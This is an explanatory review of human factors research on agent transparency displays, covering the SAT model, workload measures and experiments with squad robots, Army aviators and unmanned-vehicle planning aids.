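# Agent transparency and operator workload: what extra information costs, and whether integrated displays offset it

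## What operators are shown and how their workload is measured

Agent transparency is a property of the displays people use to supervise robots, automated planners and AI software agents. A transparent display shows the operator what the agent is doing, why, and what outcome it predicts. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested these displays mostly in simulated military missions, but also in cars, aircraft and nuclear control rooms. They want to know whether the extra information improves operators' decisions and how much mental effort it takes to absorb.

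In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), the operator sits at one monitor and sends one of two unmanned vehicles to search an area. A decision aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A and lists the other as Plan B, and its proposal is right on 80% of missions. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily an outsider could discover it, and lower scores are better. The scores are weighted differently from mission to mission. On one mission the weights might be 80%, 10% and 10%, so the operator can decide by comparing a single score, and on another 40%, 40% and 20%, so the operator has to compare at least two. Symbols on the map show rain and other conditions, which change a vehicle's scores only if they lie on its route.

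With low transparency, the operator sees the proposal and a table in which the heavier-weighted scores have taller rows, and must work out the rest mentally. Suppose, for illustration, that one vehicle has a travel-time score of 40 and that rain on its route adds 15. The operator must find the rain symbol, check that it lies on the route, see that it affects time and not fuel, add 15 to 40, and remember 55 while doing the same for the other vehicle. With high transparency, a bar graph shows the total of 55, with the rain symbol and the added 15 above the bar and a green border around the vehicle the Recommender rates better. The table also marks the better vehicle on every score. If the Recommender has not accounted for the rain, the symbol is missing from the graph, and an operator who compares the graph with the map can catch the mistake. High transparency therefore adds information to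 the screen but leaves the operator less to work out, at least if they don't check every bar against the map.

### The three levels of the SAT model

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) distinguishes two nearly opposite meanings of "transparency" in this literature. Engineers of remote-controlled robots may call a system transparent when the operator can forget that it is there and act as if on the spot. In the experiments on workload, transparency means that the designer deliberately displays the machine's workings.

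Most designers who need a transparency scheme use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Situation awareness means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them, and projecting what comes next. SAT has three corresponding levels. Level 1 covers the agent's goals and current actions, Level 2 its reasoning, and Level 3 the outcomes it projects, often with a statement of how uncertain they are. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues describe, operators watched a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Level 1 was the robot's current resources, Level 2 the priorities it applied in following the squad, and Level 3 the effect of its choices on its future resources.

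In the vehicle task, low transparency corresponds roughly to Level 1 and high transparency to all three levels together, so a difference between the two conditions cannot be attributed to the reasoning or the projections alone. All 17 studies in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues likewise compared less information with more, step by step, so none could fully separate the effect of the amount of information from the effect of its kind. An earlier review that they summarise found that researchers disagreed about which information belongs to which level, so two experiments on "Level 2 transparency" may have shown their operators rather different things.

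### Mental workload and the ways to measure it

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Overload occurs when several tasks compete for the same resources and together demand more than the person has. Experimenters cannot measure workload directly, so they infer it from operators' reports, eye measurements, or performance on a second task.

The most common instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, the operator rates each scale from 0 to 100 and then goes through all possible pairs of scales, choosing in each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. Six scales make 15 pairs. The number of times that the operator chose a scale is its weight, so the weights lie between 0 and 5 and add up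 to 15. The overall score is the weighted average:

Overall workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

where r is a rating and w its weight.

An overall workload score can stay the same while the ratings it averages change. For example, if an operator gives effort a weight of 4 and frustration a weight of 3, a new display that raises the effort rating by 15 points and lowers the frustration rating by 20 adds 60 to the weighted sum and subtracts 60, so the overall score does not change. Real displays can also have opposing effects. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), participants who had to attend to more information about the situation and the AI's assessments reported more effort, but also less frustration and better performance. An overall score alone would not show that pattern. It also leaves out any scale that the operator never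 chooses, however high its rating, because that scale has a weight of zero.

Timing is another weakness, because operators usually fill in the NASA-TLX after a whole block of trials. In the first of their two experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues randomly mixed missions with low and high transparency within one block of 100, so the questionnaire at the end of that block could not measure the difference between them. The participants also chose between the pairs of scales only once, at the end of the experiment, so the weights could not reflect a change in the source of their workload from one block to the next. For the second experiment, the team gave each transparency condition its own block and switched to a single rating from 1 to 10 after every mission, with five seconds to answer. Such ratings follow changes in workload closely, but a single number does not show whether the operator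 was hurried, frustrated or thinking hard. Any rating also depends on what people notice about their own effort and how they use the scale.

Eye tracking avoids self-report. Experimenters often treat a long fixation, in which the eye rests on one spot, as a sign that the viewer is processing more information there. This is a fair inference about visual processing but a much weaker one about total workload. In the vehicle task, an operator who studies a bar for longer may be doing so instead of adding up numbers from the map. The fixation would reflect the effort of reading the bar but would not directly show the addition the operator avoided. Pupil size is a broader measure, since the pupil widens with mental effort of any kind. However, it also reacts to light, and a display with more or brighter graphics changes the light that reaches the eye. Unless the experimenter controls for brightness,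 pupil size is least reliable for comparing sparse and rich displays.

The remaining method adds a second task, such as watching for threats, and treats worse performance on it as evidence that the main task has used up the operator's spare capacity. Two tasks interfere when they draw on the same resources, so performance on a visual search task may drop when the display adds reading but barely improve when it reduces mental arithmetic. Operators can also protect the second task by neglecting the main one, so the scores on both should be read together.

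### Costs and savings

The worry that transparency raises workload is a natural one. Fallon, Blaha and colleagues (2019), in *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency*, state it as a balance that developers have to strike: operators need to see the principles behind an automated analysis if they are to trust it appropriately, yet displaying them may add to their workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues set out the opposite consideration as well. Information that is directly visible does not have to be held in working memory, and judging an agent should be easier with information about it than without. The two considerations fit into one line:

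Change in workload = (looking and reading added) − (searching, remembering and calculating removed)

This line is a form of bookkeeping, not a measured law. Its terms have no common unit, and the usual workload score gives only their net result. It is still useful because it shows that whether workload rises or falls depends on what the operator would otherwise have had to do. The display can spare an operator who must compare two vehicles a good deal of arithmetic. Someone who only watches a robot, with no decision to make, may never have done that calculation, so for them the second bracket is close to zero. An operator who recalculates every value to check it has the extra reading to do and saves very little work.

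Workload can also fall because the operator stops checking the agent's advice. Tatasciore and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which higher transparency made people more inclined to agree with the agent, while correct rejections (refusals of wrong advice) did not increase or even decreased. A lower workload rating is therefore an improvement only if the operator still catches the agent's mistakes. Experimenters can check this in the vehicle task because they count correct rejections separately from hits, in which the operator accepts correct advice.

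Display design affects how long operators spend reading and how much they have to calculate. Paragraphs of text take longer to read than icons, and a graph that combines several numbers saves operators more calculation than a list of the same numbers. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, another experiment with unmanned vehicles, found faster correct decisions and lower workload ratings with high transparency than with medium transparency. Earlier work had found slower decisions or no benefit to workload. The paper attributes the difference to its use of icons and graphics, since the earlier displays mostly used text. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between different experiments. A proper test would give operators the same information in both forms.

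Designers often recommend an "integrated" display as the remedy, but the word has two meanings. Integration of location puts the agent's information inside the display the operator already uses, rather than on a separate one the operator must remember to check. This mainly reduces eye movements and shifts of attention. Integration of form merges several values into one graphic, which mainly reduces how much the operator must remember and calculate. The proximity compatibility principle, which says that information people must combine in their heads should be placed together, applies to both. A display can be integrated in one way but not the other. For example, the Recommender's bars merge a score, its correction and the result in a single graphic, but they appear in a separate panel from the map where the operator finds the raw information.

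### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed research on these effects. They searched three databases for peer-reviewed work published between January 2000 and January 2021 and found 1,575 papers after removing duplicates. They kept experimental studies from safety-critical fields that compared degrees of transparency and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. Only 17 met the criteria, the oldest from 2014.

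Two of the 17 studies showed higher workload with more transparency. The others that reported a result for workload found either no change or a reduction. Neither of the two exceptions is a straightforward report of harder thinking. In one, people watching the squad robot had longer eye fixations, but another study in the sample that recorded fixation durations found no difference. In the other, people supervising a simple robot on a track had higher NASA-TLX scores, mainly because they rated physical demand higher. The experimenters suggested that the robot's messages contained more text and that participants experienced the extra reading as physical work. If they are right, the added workload came from reading, though it appeared on an unexpected scale.

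The review also divides the studies by what the operator had to do.

| Operator's task | Studies | Workload with more transparency | Performance with more transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the agent's proposals | 6 | No change in any study that measured it | Mostly better acceptance of right proposals and rejection of wrong ones; response times mixed |
| Supervising, and stepping in when needed | 5 | Mostly lower; one increase; no change in one nuclear experiment | Mostly better; worse in that same nuclear experiment |
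| Monitoring only | 6 | Unclear: longer fixations in one study, lower workload in another, otherwise no change | Hardly measured |

Transparency gives operators more to process but can save them calculation, and this trade-off explains some of the results. People who only monitor have the least to gain from a ready-made calculation, and the workload increase measured by eye tracking appeared among them. In the nuclear experiment that found no benefit, operators had to watch dedicated displays of the agent's activities in addition to the plant. But if saved calculation were the only factor, workload should have fallen among people who answered proposals, and in these studies it did not. The trade-off also doesn't explain the reduction among the monitoring studies, which came from an experiment in which an automated wingman, an aircraft flying alongside the participant's own, communicated that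 it would support the participant and correct errors. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that knowing of this support lowered the effort people put into their own tasks.

Twelve of the 17 studies in the review used participants without expertise in the work, typically students or local residents. Only four used people with relevant experience: licensed nuclear operators, airline pilots and, in two cases, ordinary drivers. Sample sizes ran from 10 to 176. Failing to find a difference in a small sample is weak evidence that there is none, so some of the "no change" results may hide small increases or decreases in workload. The studies measured workload with different instruments, from the NASA-TLX to a scale of perceived task complexity, and many reported too few statistics for the reviewers to calculate an average effect. The reviewers instead interpreted the pattern of results to conclude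 that transparency can help "without the cost of added mental workload" when people respond to proposals or supervise. They add that the display must be adequately designed, which is a substantial condition given the results in the table.

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) pools the numerical results of 81 studies, by Rajabiyazdi's count. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a thesis that Wickens co-advised, gives the main effect sizes from that meta-analysis. Transparency raised trust by 0.81 and dependence on the agent by 0.45, and lowered the error rate by 0.99. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.8 is a large effect. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) lists the meta-analysis among the reviews that indicate transparency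 makes the use of automation more accurate without increasing perceived workload or decision time.

Within these averages, transparency reduced errors less during recovery from an automation failure (an effect of −0.44) than in routine work (−1.02), and it increased dependence on the agent more (0.92 versus 0.22). Recovering from such failures is the main reason for having operators. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if some of the mental effort that transparency saves had gone into checking, though the figures do not establish the cause.

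Rajabiyazdi (2023) reaches a far more sceptical conclusion in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, a presentation of her doctoral work at the University of Toronto. She found 46 eligible experiments. Because one might disclose a single type of information and another half a dozen, she grouped the comparisons by how many types the display added, and pooled only task performance. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she writes that one cannot conclude from one such group, of ten studies, that transparency improves performance on average. In her own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic components with the help of a machine-learning model, which came with a graph of the factors behind its verdict, a set of decision rules, or both. Here too, she found no evidence that presenting the rationale improved reliance, trust,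 performance or workload.

Rajabiyazdi's result does not directly contradict the large effects in Sargent and colleagues. An average of ten comparable studies is less certain than an average of dozens of mixed ones, but it is also less likely to combine displays that have little in common. She draws no conclusion about workload itself because she had not yet pooled the 20 or so experiments that measured it.

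*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies from the neighbouring field of adaptive automation, in which tasks move back and forth between person and machine as conditions change. It reports a reduction in subjective workload of about 0.50. Relieving people of a task lowers their workload, so this figure can't be used to estimate what happens when they keep the task and are shown more information about the agent.

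In the newest synthesis on transparency itself, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their group's experiments with the two-vehicle task. Higher transparency helped people use the advice more accurately and decide faster, increased their trust and reduced their perceived workload. This is a better result than the "no change" that the 2022 review recorded for people who answer proposals. However, it covers one research group and one family of tasks, in which the high-transparency display does much of the operator's arithmetic.

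## A squad robot that displays its reasoning

The Autonomous Squad Member is a small unmanned ground vehicle that travels with soldiers on foot. In the US Army Research Laboratory's computer simulation, a participant playing a soldier follows the robot's progress on a display. The participant doesn't steer the robot or approve its decisions, so the display can save little mental effort, and any workload added by the extra information should be easier to see than in a decision task.

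### What the display adds at each level

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, gave each of three groups of 15 students a different version of the display. In all three versions, a vehicle icon moved along a fixed path. Group 1 had four icons for the robot's resources (perception, battery, mechanical condition and communication), coloured green, yellow or red by condition. Group 2 also had coloured zones on the map, which showed why the resources changed. A red zone meant possible enemy shelling, jammed communications or difficult ground, and a green zone meant support from friendly units, clear communications or easy ground. Group 3 had all of this and a second set of resource icons for the expected state at the end of the route. The opacity of each zone also showed whether the information about it was certain.

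Each participant watched six scenarios and answered recurring questions, such as which resources were green or why one of them had dropped. They rated their workload once during each scenario and filled in the NASA-TLX after it. They had no second task, and the work was passive enough that the experimenters set up a camera in case a participant began to fall asleep.

Boyce and colleagues predicted that workload would rise as they added information. The average NASA-TLX scores were 38.1, 37.2 and 41.4 out of 100 for groups 1, 2 and 3, and neither workload measure showed a significant difference. The published test on the NASA-TLX (p = .75) compares the pattern of the six scales between groups, not the overall scores. A test on the overall scores would not have been significant either, because with 15 people per group and a standard deviation of about 17 points, two groups would have to differ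 by roughly 13 points. The 95% confidence interval for the change from group 1 to group 3, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 10 points lower to 16 points higher. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a fairly large increase, and Boyce and colleagues say it is best treated as a pilot.

The ratings may also have been flat because participants ignored parts of the display. When the experimenters asked which parts they had used or found useful, 14 of the 15 people in group 1 named the resource icons, and 11 in group 2 named the zones. In group 3, 12 people named the current resource icons and three named the zones. Nobody named the predicted icons or the uncertainty markings. None of the eight recurring questions asked directly what would happen next, so people could answer them without the projections. An operator who ignores a symbol spends little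 effort on it, so group 3's ratings are poor evidence that people can absorb projections without extra effort.

The laboratory's next experiments each compared four displays. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) found that situation awareness was best and trust was greater when the display showed predicted outcomes along with the robot's plans and reasons. Workload did not differ between the displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe the sort of symbols designers used at this stage. A clock icon could mean that the robot's priority was to save time, and a red box next to a clock could mean that it expected to lose time. A light red border around an event could indicate uncertainty.

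In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017), sixty participants watched the robot while looking for threats in a virtual environment. With the displays that covered higher SAT levels, they had better situation awareness and more trust in the robot. They also showed more "cognitive processing", but the experiment again found no difference in reported workload. The extra processing fits the eye-tracking result in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, where people's fixations on the squad robot's display grew longer as it gained symbols for priorities, predicted outcomes and uncertainty.

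### From an added symbol to a longer look

Suppose the robot leaves its expected path and a red box appears next to the clock icon. The participant is watching a street for threats and must first find the box among the other symbols. Every symbol on the display can lengthen this search, especially if several share a colour. In the fullest display that Boyce and colleagues tested, red could mark a resource that was low, a resource that would be low later, or a dangerous zone.

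The participant then has to remember what the symbol means, because a red box beside a clock does not look like a delay. This should become quicker with practice. Boyce and colleagues suspected that effort fell as their participants got used to the interface, because the six maps always came in the same order.

Knowing that the robot will lose time is of little use until the participant relates it to the scene. The participant has to work out whether there is an obstacle on the usual path, or whether the robot is avoiding shelling even though its stated priority is to save time. To do this, the participant looks back and forth between the box, the priority icon and the map, keeping one in mind while looking at another.

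While participants read the display, their eyes are off the street. People see fine detail only near the point where their eyes rest, so they may miss a threat that appears during that time. Suppose that one check of the display takes eight fixations of 0.25 seconds each, for a total of two seconds. If each fixation lengthens to 0.3 seconds, the check takes 2.4 seconds. If the new symbols also require four more fixations, it takes 3.6 seconds. Fixation duration mainly measures decoding, so on its own it would show the first increase but miss the second, larger one. To measure the search and the time away from the street, an experimenter also has to count the fixations and record where they fall.

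### Why the ratings may have stayed the same

Van de Merwe and colleagues interpret the longer fixations as a sign of extra visual processing. The extra processing may have been real but too slight for people to notice. Someone with capacity to spare can look at a few more symbols without feeling busier, and the ratings around 40 in the first experiment suggest that people watching this robot had plenty of spare capacity. If this explanation is right, the extra processing should cause busy operators to miss threats at first and to give higher ratings later.

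The longer looks may also have been useful. In the 2017 experiment, people learned more about the robot from the displays they processed more, and they probably could not have learned it without looking. But a fixation that improves someone's understanding of the robot still takes time away from the street. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the soldier needs to know. The robot's reasons are useful to a soldier who must decide whether to follow it into an alley, but may not be to one who only has to keep it in sight.

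A third possibility is that the display added visual work and removed an equal amount of mental work. The first experiment suggests that it removed little mental work. When asked why a resource had dropped, group 1 scored 31% and group 2, which saw the zones, scored 86%. Group 1 had no information about the zones, so Boyce and colleagues considered the question unfair to that group and left it out of their comparison of all three groups. People could not have worked out what the zones told them, so the zones added knowledge without saving much effort. Two experiments with four displays each also found no differences in workload, so the savings would have had to match the added reading at every step, which would be a coincidence.

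The best explanation of the 2017 result therefore seems to be that participants engaged usefully with the display and had enough spare capacity for the extra effort. But the evidence for longer fixations is thin, since the only other experiment in the review that measured fixation duration found no significant change. If the effect is real, it may depend on the particular symbols or on how much the participants wanted to know.

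Wright and colleagues at the same laboratory later tested a display that gave more detailed reasons, adding the factors behind the surface-level information about the robot. Participants again watched for threats in the surroundings as a second task. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the added detail did not affect situation awareness, workload, target detection or the time people took to identify and assess events. This is evidence against both a large benefit and a large hidden demand on attention, since a display that took much attention away from the surroundings should have made people miss more targets. In *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, an Army Research Laboratory news release about the experiment, Wright says researchers need to find out which tasks require a deeper understanding of an agent's reasoning.

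A harder second task would separate these explanations. The experimenter could increase the number of threats until participants began to miss some with the simplest display, then add the robot's reasons. If participants missed more threats, the added information would be interfering with the task. If they missed no more and still understood the robot better, looking at the reasons would interfere very little. To test whether the reasons also save effort, the experimenter would need to give participants a decision to make, such as choosing the squad's route based on the robot's condition.

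### When the robot explains itself in text

In the experiment with the simple track robot, where NASA-TLX scores rose mainly on physical demand, the robot explained its actions in sentences. This is apparently the experiment in *Robot Transparency and Team Orientation Effects on Human–Robot Teaming*, which Guznov, Lyons and five colleagues published in 2020. Participants had to put the robot back on the track whenever it strayed. In one version, the robot reported what it detected and what it was doing, for example that there was an obstacle on the right and so it was turning left. A fuller version added that it was turning to avoid a collision.

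The experimenters' explanation, that operators had more to read, is plausible given the two sample messages that van de Merwe and colleagues quote. The longer message has 18 words and the shorter has 12, so at an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the longer one takes an extra 1.5 seconds each time. The extra words explain that the robot is turning away from an obstacle to avoid hitting it, which most people would have assumed. They add reading and save almost no thinking, which fits the experiment's finding of no improvement in situation awareness or performance.

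The rise in physical demand could have other explanations. The participants also had manual work to do, and if the messages distracted them, they may have had to correct the robot more often. Performance didn't differ, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The rise could also be due to chance. If an experimenter tests six independent scales at the usual 5% level, there is a 26% probability that at least one will appear to change when nothing has. The NASA-TLX scales tend to rise and fall together, which lowers this figure somewhat. An experiment that gave the same explanations as speech or symbols could test directly whether reading caused the increase. If it did, the increase should shrink or disappear.

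The contrast with the squad robot suggests that people notice the effort of reading sentences more readily than the effort of looking at symbols. But the tasks also differed. Participants in the text experiment had to intervene, so reading took time away from watching the track, while people watching the squad robot could usually finish looking at its display before they had to respond to anything.

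### Measuring efficiency with the capacity coefficient

An overall workload rating combines the effort added by reading with the effort saved in thinking, and eye fixations measure only part of the reading. Fallon and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory proposed a measure based on response times, called the capacity coefficient. It compares how fast a person answers with two sources of information with how fast they would answer if they processed each source independently, with neither slowing nor helping the other.

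For a task in which either source alone is enough for an answer, the standard formula is:

C(t) = H₁₂(t) / [H₁(t) + H₂(t)], where H(t) = −ln S(t)

S(t) is the share of trials on which the person has not yet answered by time t. The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for each source alone, and 12 for both together. The logarithm turns the product of independent events' probabilities into a sum.

Suppose an operator must say whether a robot is in trouble. Within two seconds, the operator answers on 50% of trials with the status icons alone and on 40% with the robot's explanation alone, which leaves shares of 0.5 and 0.6 unanswered. If the operator processed both sources in parallel without interference, the unanswered share with both displayed would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so 70% of trials would be answered in that time. If only 60% are, the coefficient is 0.92 / (0.69 + 0.51), or about 0.76. If 80% are,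 it is about 1.34. A value of 1 means that the operator handled the two sources as efficiently as independent processing predicts. A lower value means that the sources interfered with each other or competed for limited capacity, and a higher value means that the operator processed them together more efficiently than expected.

In the example, the operator's chance of finishing early rose from 50% with the icons to 60% with both sources. It should have reached 70% simply because two sources give the operator two chances to finish early. The additional information helped less than it could have, but a plain comparison of speeds would have shown only the improvement.

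Some tasks require the operator to finish with both sources, for example to check whether the robot's explanation agrees with its status. The formula for these uses F(t), the share of trials already answered:

C(t) = [ln F₁(t) + ln F₂(t)] / ln F₁₂(t)

The values have the same interpretation. An experimenter who chose the wrong formula could mistake the necessary time for a second check for inefficiency.

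The coefficient can change over the course of a response, so it might show that an explanation slows people's quick answers but speeds up their difficult ones. However, it requires many timed responses, including some with each source alone, and a person who only watches a robot gives none. Because it measures only speed, the experimenter has to check accuracy separately. Fallon and colleagues use data from one participant to demonstrate how to measure the effect of transparency on efficiency, but they do not estimate how large that effect is for operators in general.

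### Twenty-four aviators with an automation panel

The most recent attempt to combine several kinds of measurement is *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Twenty-four Army aviators, with an average of about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once on a computer: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a drifting circle on target and balancing fuel tanks. An automated assistant could take over any of the tasks and hand it back. In half of the ten-minute blocks it did so by itself, and in the other half it only made suggestions.

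In the transparent condition, but not the opaque one, an extra panel showed the assistant's running estimate of the aviator's workload and the thresholds at which it would act. Aviators could also use the panel to change, to some extent, how the assistant made decisions, so the conditions differed in control as well as information.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload, and they recommend that Army aircraft hide such panels by default in demanding phases of flight. Their statistical case relies on a test that pooled ten measures (p = .002). When they tested the measures separately, only multitasking efficiency and the score for responding to warning lights differed significantly between the displays. The published averages for both are better with the panel visible.

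| Measure | Panel hidden | Panel visible | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX, 0 to 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
| Workload rating during the task, 1 to 10 | 5.2 | 5.3 | No |
| Widening of the pupil from baseline | 9.3% | 5.6% | No |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Warning-light score | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Comprehension of the situation, 0 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes |
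| Projection of what comes next, 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Average revisits of the eyes to the tracking task | 3.6 | 2.9 | Yes |

These figures are averages across the blocks in which the assistant acted by itself and those in which it made suggestions. Vogl and colleagues had reversed the signs of the efficiency and warning-light scores so that a higher number would mean more workload, and the table restores the original direction. A sign error is a likely source of the contradiction. Vogl and colleagues also write that people projected future events better without the panel, but the published scores are much better with it. Swapping the column headings would not resolve the problem, because the comprehension scores, which now agree with the text, would then contradict it. Unless the published averages contain another error, the experiment does not support the conclusion that the panel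 raised workload.

Workload ratings barely changed, as with the squad robot. Pupils widened less with the panel visible, which would suggest less effort, but the difference was not significant. The team tried to correct for the panel's effect on screen brightness by recording half of the resting baseline with each display.

Vogl and colleagues did not use fixation duration as a measure of workload, so they could not test whether fuller displays lengthen fixations. Their eye tracking is relevant to the time operators spend looking away from their other work, because with the panel visible, the aviators looked back at the tracking task about 19% less often and at the fuel task about 12% less often. Both reductions were significant, but scores on the two tasks did not differ significantly between the displays.

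## Planning aids for several unmanned vehicles

An operator choosing between two plans for a team of vehicles must imagine how each would go and judge which would work better, unlike someone who only watches a robot. An agent that displays its reasoning and predictions can do part of this work. Two experiments on defending a military base tested such displays. In both, people made better decisions with more information and rated their workload about the same, but in one they also took longer to decide.

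### Choosing a plan to defend a base

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants gave orders to a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent proposed a Plan A, its first choice, and a Plan B. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different version of the display in each block. In three of the eight missions in each block, Plan A was wrong because the agent lacked information that the participant had, such as a change in what the commander wanted.

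*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department's research group, describes the displays and gives the detailed results. Before each mission, participants received four intelligence messages, only two of them relevant, and had to check the proposed plan against them. The simplest display showed the basic plan without any reasons. The second added a text box and a "sprocket", a wheel whose wedges varied in size and colour to represent factors such as speed, coverage and vehicle suitability. The third marked what the agent was unsure of by making the wedge and the vehicle icon transparent and adding a line of text such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

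| Display | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals rejected | Correct decisions in 8 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

The percentages for the plan-only display follow from the improvements that Bhaskara reports, and the last column combines five right proposals with three wrong ones. A participant who accepted every proposal would have been right five times out of eight, and people who saw just the plan did only slightly better.

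The reasoning probably helped because it showed participants what the agent had taken into account. If the sprocket showed that the agent favoured a fast vehicle, and the participant had just read that the commander cared more about coverage, the participant could see why the proposal was wrong. The uncertainty markings then raised correct rejections by another 14 percentage points. Bhaskara's explanation is that they encouraged participants to question the agent. Participants did not also reject more of the right proposals, as they would have if they had simply become more suspicious.

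Response times and workload ratings did not rise as the display showed more information, and Mercado and colleagues report no increase in their objective workload data either. Operators made better decisions with no measured increase in response time, as one would expect if reading replaced some of their thinking. The same result could occur if the extra reading took too little time for the experiment to detect.

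The task was easier than real supervision in one respect, because everything the display showed about the agent's reasoning and uncertainty was accurate, even when the agent's proposal was wrong. Participants had to notice what the agent had left out, but they never had to check whether a wedge was the wrong size.

### What a projection replaces

The third display in this experiment counts as Level 3 of the SAT model, but it added only uncertainty about a prediction. A second base-defence experiment, in Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016), *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, added the prediction in a separate step. According to Bhaskara, the simplest display already included reasons. A tile called Projected Plan Success showed how much weight the agent gave to time, fuel or endurance, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. Text statements gave the reasons for each plan, for example that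 an aircraft called Hawk was the fastest available and that another vehicle, Panther, could avoid pedestrians.

The second display added a forecast of each plan's performance on the four parameters, with a sentence predicting that Hawk would arrive first and that Panther would move quickly on the base road. The third added a statement of what information the agent lacked and what it had assumed instead. In one mission, for example, it had no information on how long a search for a man would take and assumed the vehicles would find him quickly. As in the first experiment, the agent was wrong in three of eight missions.

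Without the forecast, an operator has to work through the plan in their head, which is called mental simulation. Suppose Hawk can fly for 60 minutes and needs ten minutes to reach the search area and ten to return. The operator has to find these figures, estimate how long the search will take, add up the times and check whether the fuel will last. They must then do the same for the other vehicle and the other plan while remembering the first results. If the agent assumes a 15-minute search, it can do the calculation and display that Hawk will return with 25 minutes of fuel to spare, so the operator only has to read the result.

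The operator still has to judge whether the forecast can be trusted, and may know something that the agent doesn't, for instance that fog has moved in and Hawk will have to fly slowly. A statement of uncertainty makes this judgment more precise but also returns some of the work to the operator. An operator who learns that the agent has assumed a quick search has to consider what would happen with a slow one. In the example, Hawk runs out of fuel if the search lasts more than 40 minutes. If the display gave this limit as well as the assumption, the operator would only have to judge whether the search is likely to take that long, rather than first having to calculate the limit or guess it.

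Offloading is therefore a plausible explanation for the flat workload ratings, but neither base-defence experiment measured it separately from the added reading. An experimenter could measure offloading by giving participants a second task that uses working memory, such as remembering a list of numbers, and testing whether they do it better with the forecast on the screen.

Some evidence suggests that a forecast does not always help. Bhaskara describes two route-planning experiments from 2015 in which Wright and colleagues asked participants to guide a team of soldiers from one checkpoint to the next using as few resources as possible. The simplest display coloured each section of a route by the energy or time it required. A fuller version also explained the colours, and the fullest added a bar graph predicting how each choice would affect the resources left for the whole mission. In the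 second experiment, people with the explanation used less fuel than those without it, but people who also had the forecast used more fuel than those with only the explanation. Both of these groups spent about the same time at each checkpoint. If the forecast had replaced mental simulation, it should have made decisions faster or better, but it apparently did neither. The evidence is limited because battery use did not show the same differences, nor did resource use in the first experiment.

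### Slower decisions with unchanged ratings

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, found that participants made better decisions and relied on the agent more appropriately with displays that showed more information. Participants did not perceive a significant increase in workload, but they took longer to respond, which Stowers and colleagues think was probably because there was more information to process.

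The amount of information might explain the difference from Mercado and colleagues, because the fullest display in the second experiment contained both a forecast and a statement of uncertainty. However, the 2020 article describes the three displays differently from Bhaskara. It says the first showed only a map of the vehicles and their proposed routes, the second added reasoning and the third added uncertainty. If this is the same experiment, as the task and research team suggest, the two accounts differ on whether people with the simplest display saw any reasons and whether the forecast came as a separate step. On the 2020 account, the sequence closely resembles that of Mercado and colleagues, and the slower responses may have come from the layout or the wording. Under either description, the slowdown can't be attributed to the forecast alone.

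Slower responses can be a problem even when workload ratings do not change. Operators use the NASA-TLX to rate how demanding the work was, and someone who works a little longer at the same intensity may give the same rating. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds for a decision with the simpler display and 26 with the fuller one. If one proposal arrives each minute, the operator has time left over with either display and may not notice the difference. If three arrive each minute, an operator with the simpler display just keeps up, while one with the fuller display falls another 18 seconds behind every minute. The extra reading would then lead to higher ratings, missed proposals or hurried decisions. As with the squad robot, unchanged ratings may only mean that people had capacity to spare.

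People with the fuller displays also made better decisions, so the extra seconds may have been worthwhile. Six seconds matter little if a wrong plan would send a vehicle to the wrong place for half an hour, but they may matter more if an intruder is already inside the fence. Bhaskara notes a suggestion from Chen and colleagues, who devised the SAT model, that an operator under time pressure might need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, without the reasoning. As of 2017 nobody had tested this. Omitting the reasoning would be risky in the base-defence task, where the agent's errors came from information it lacked, because the operator would have less chance to notice what was missing.

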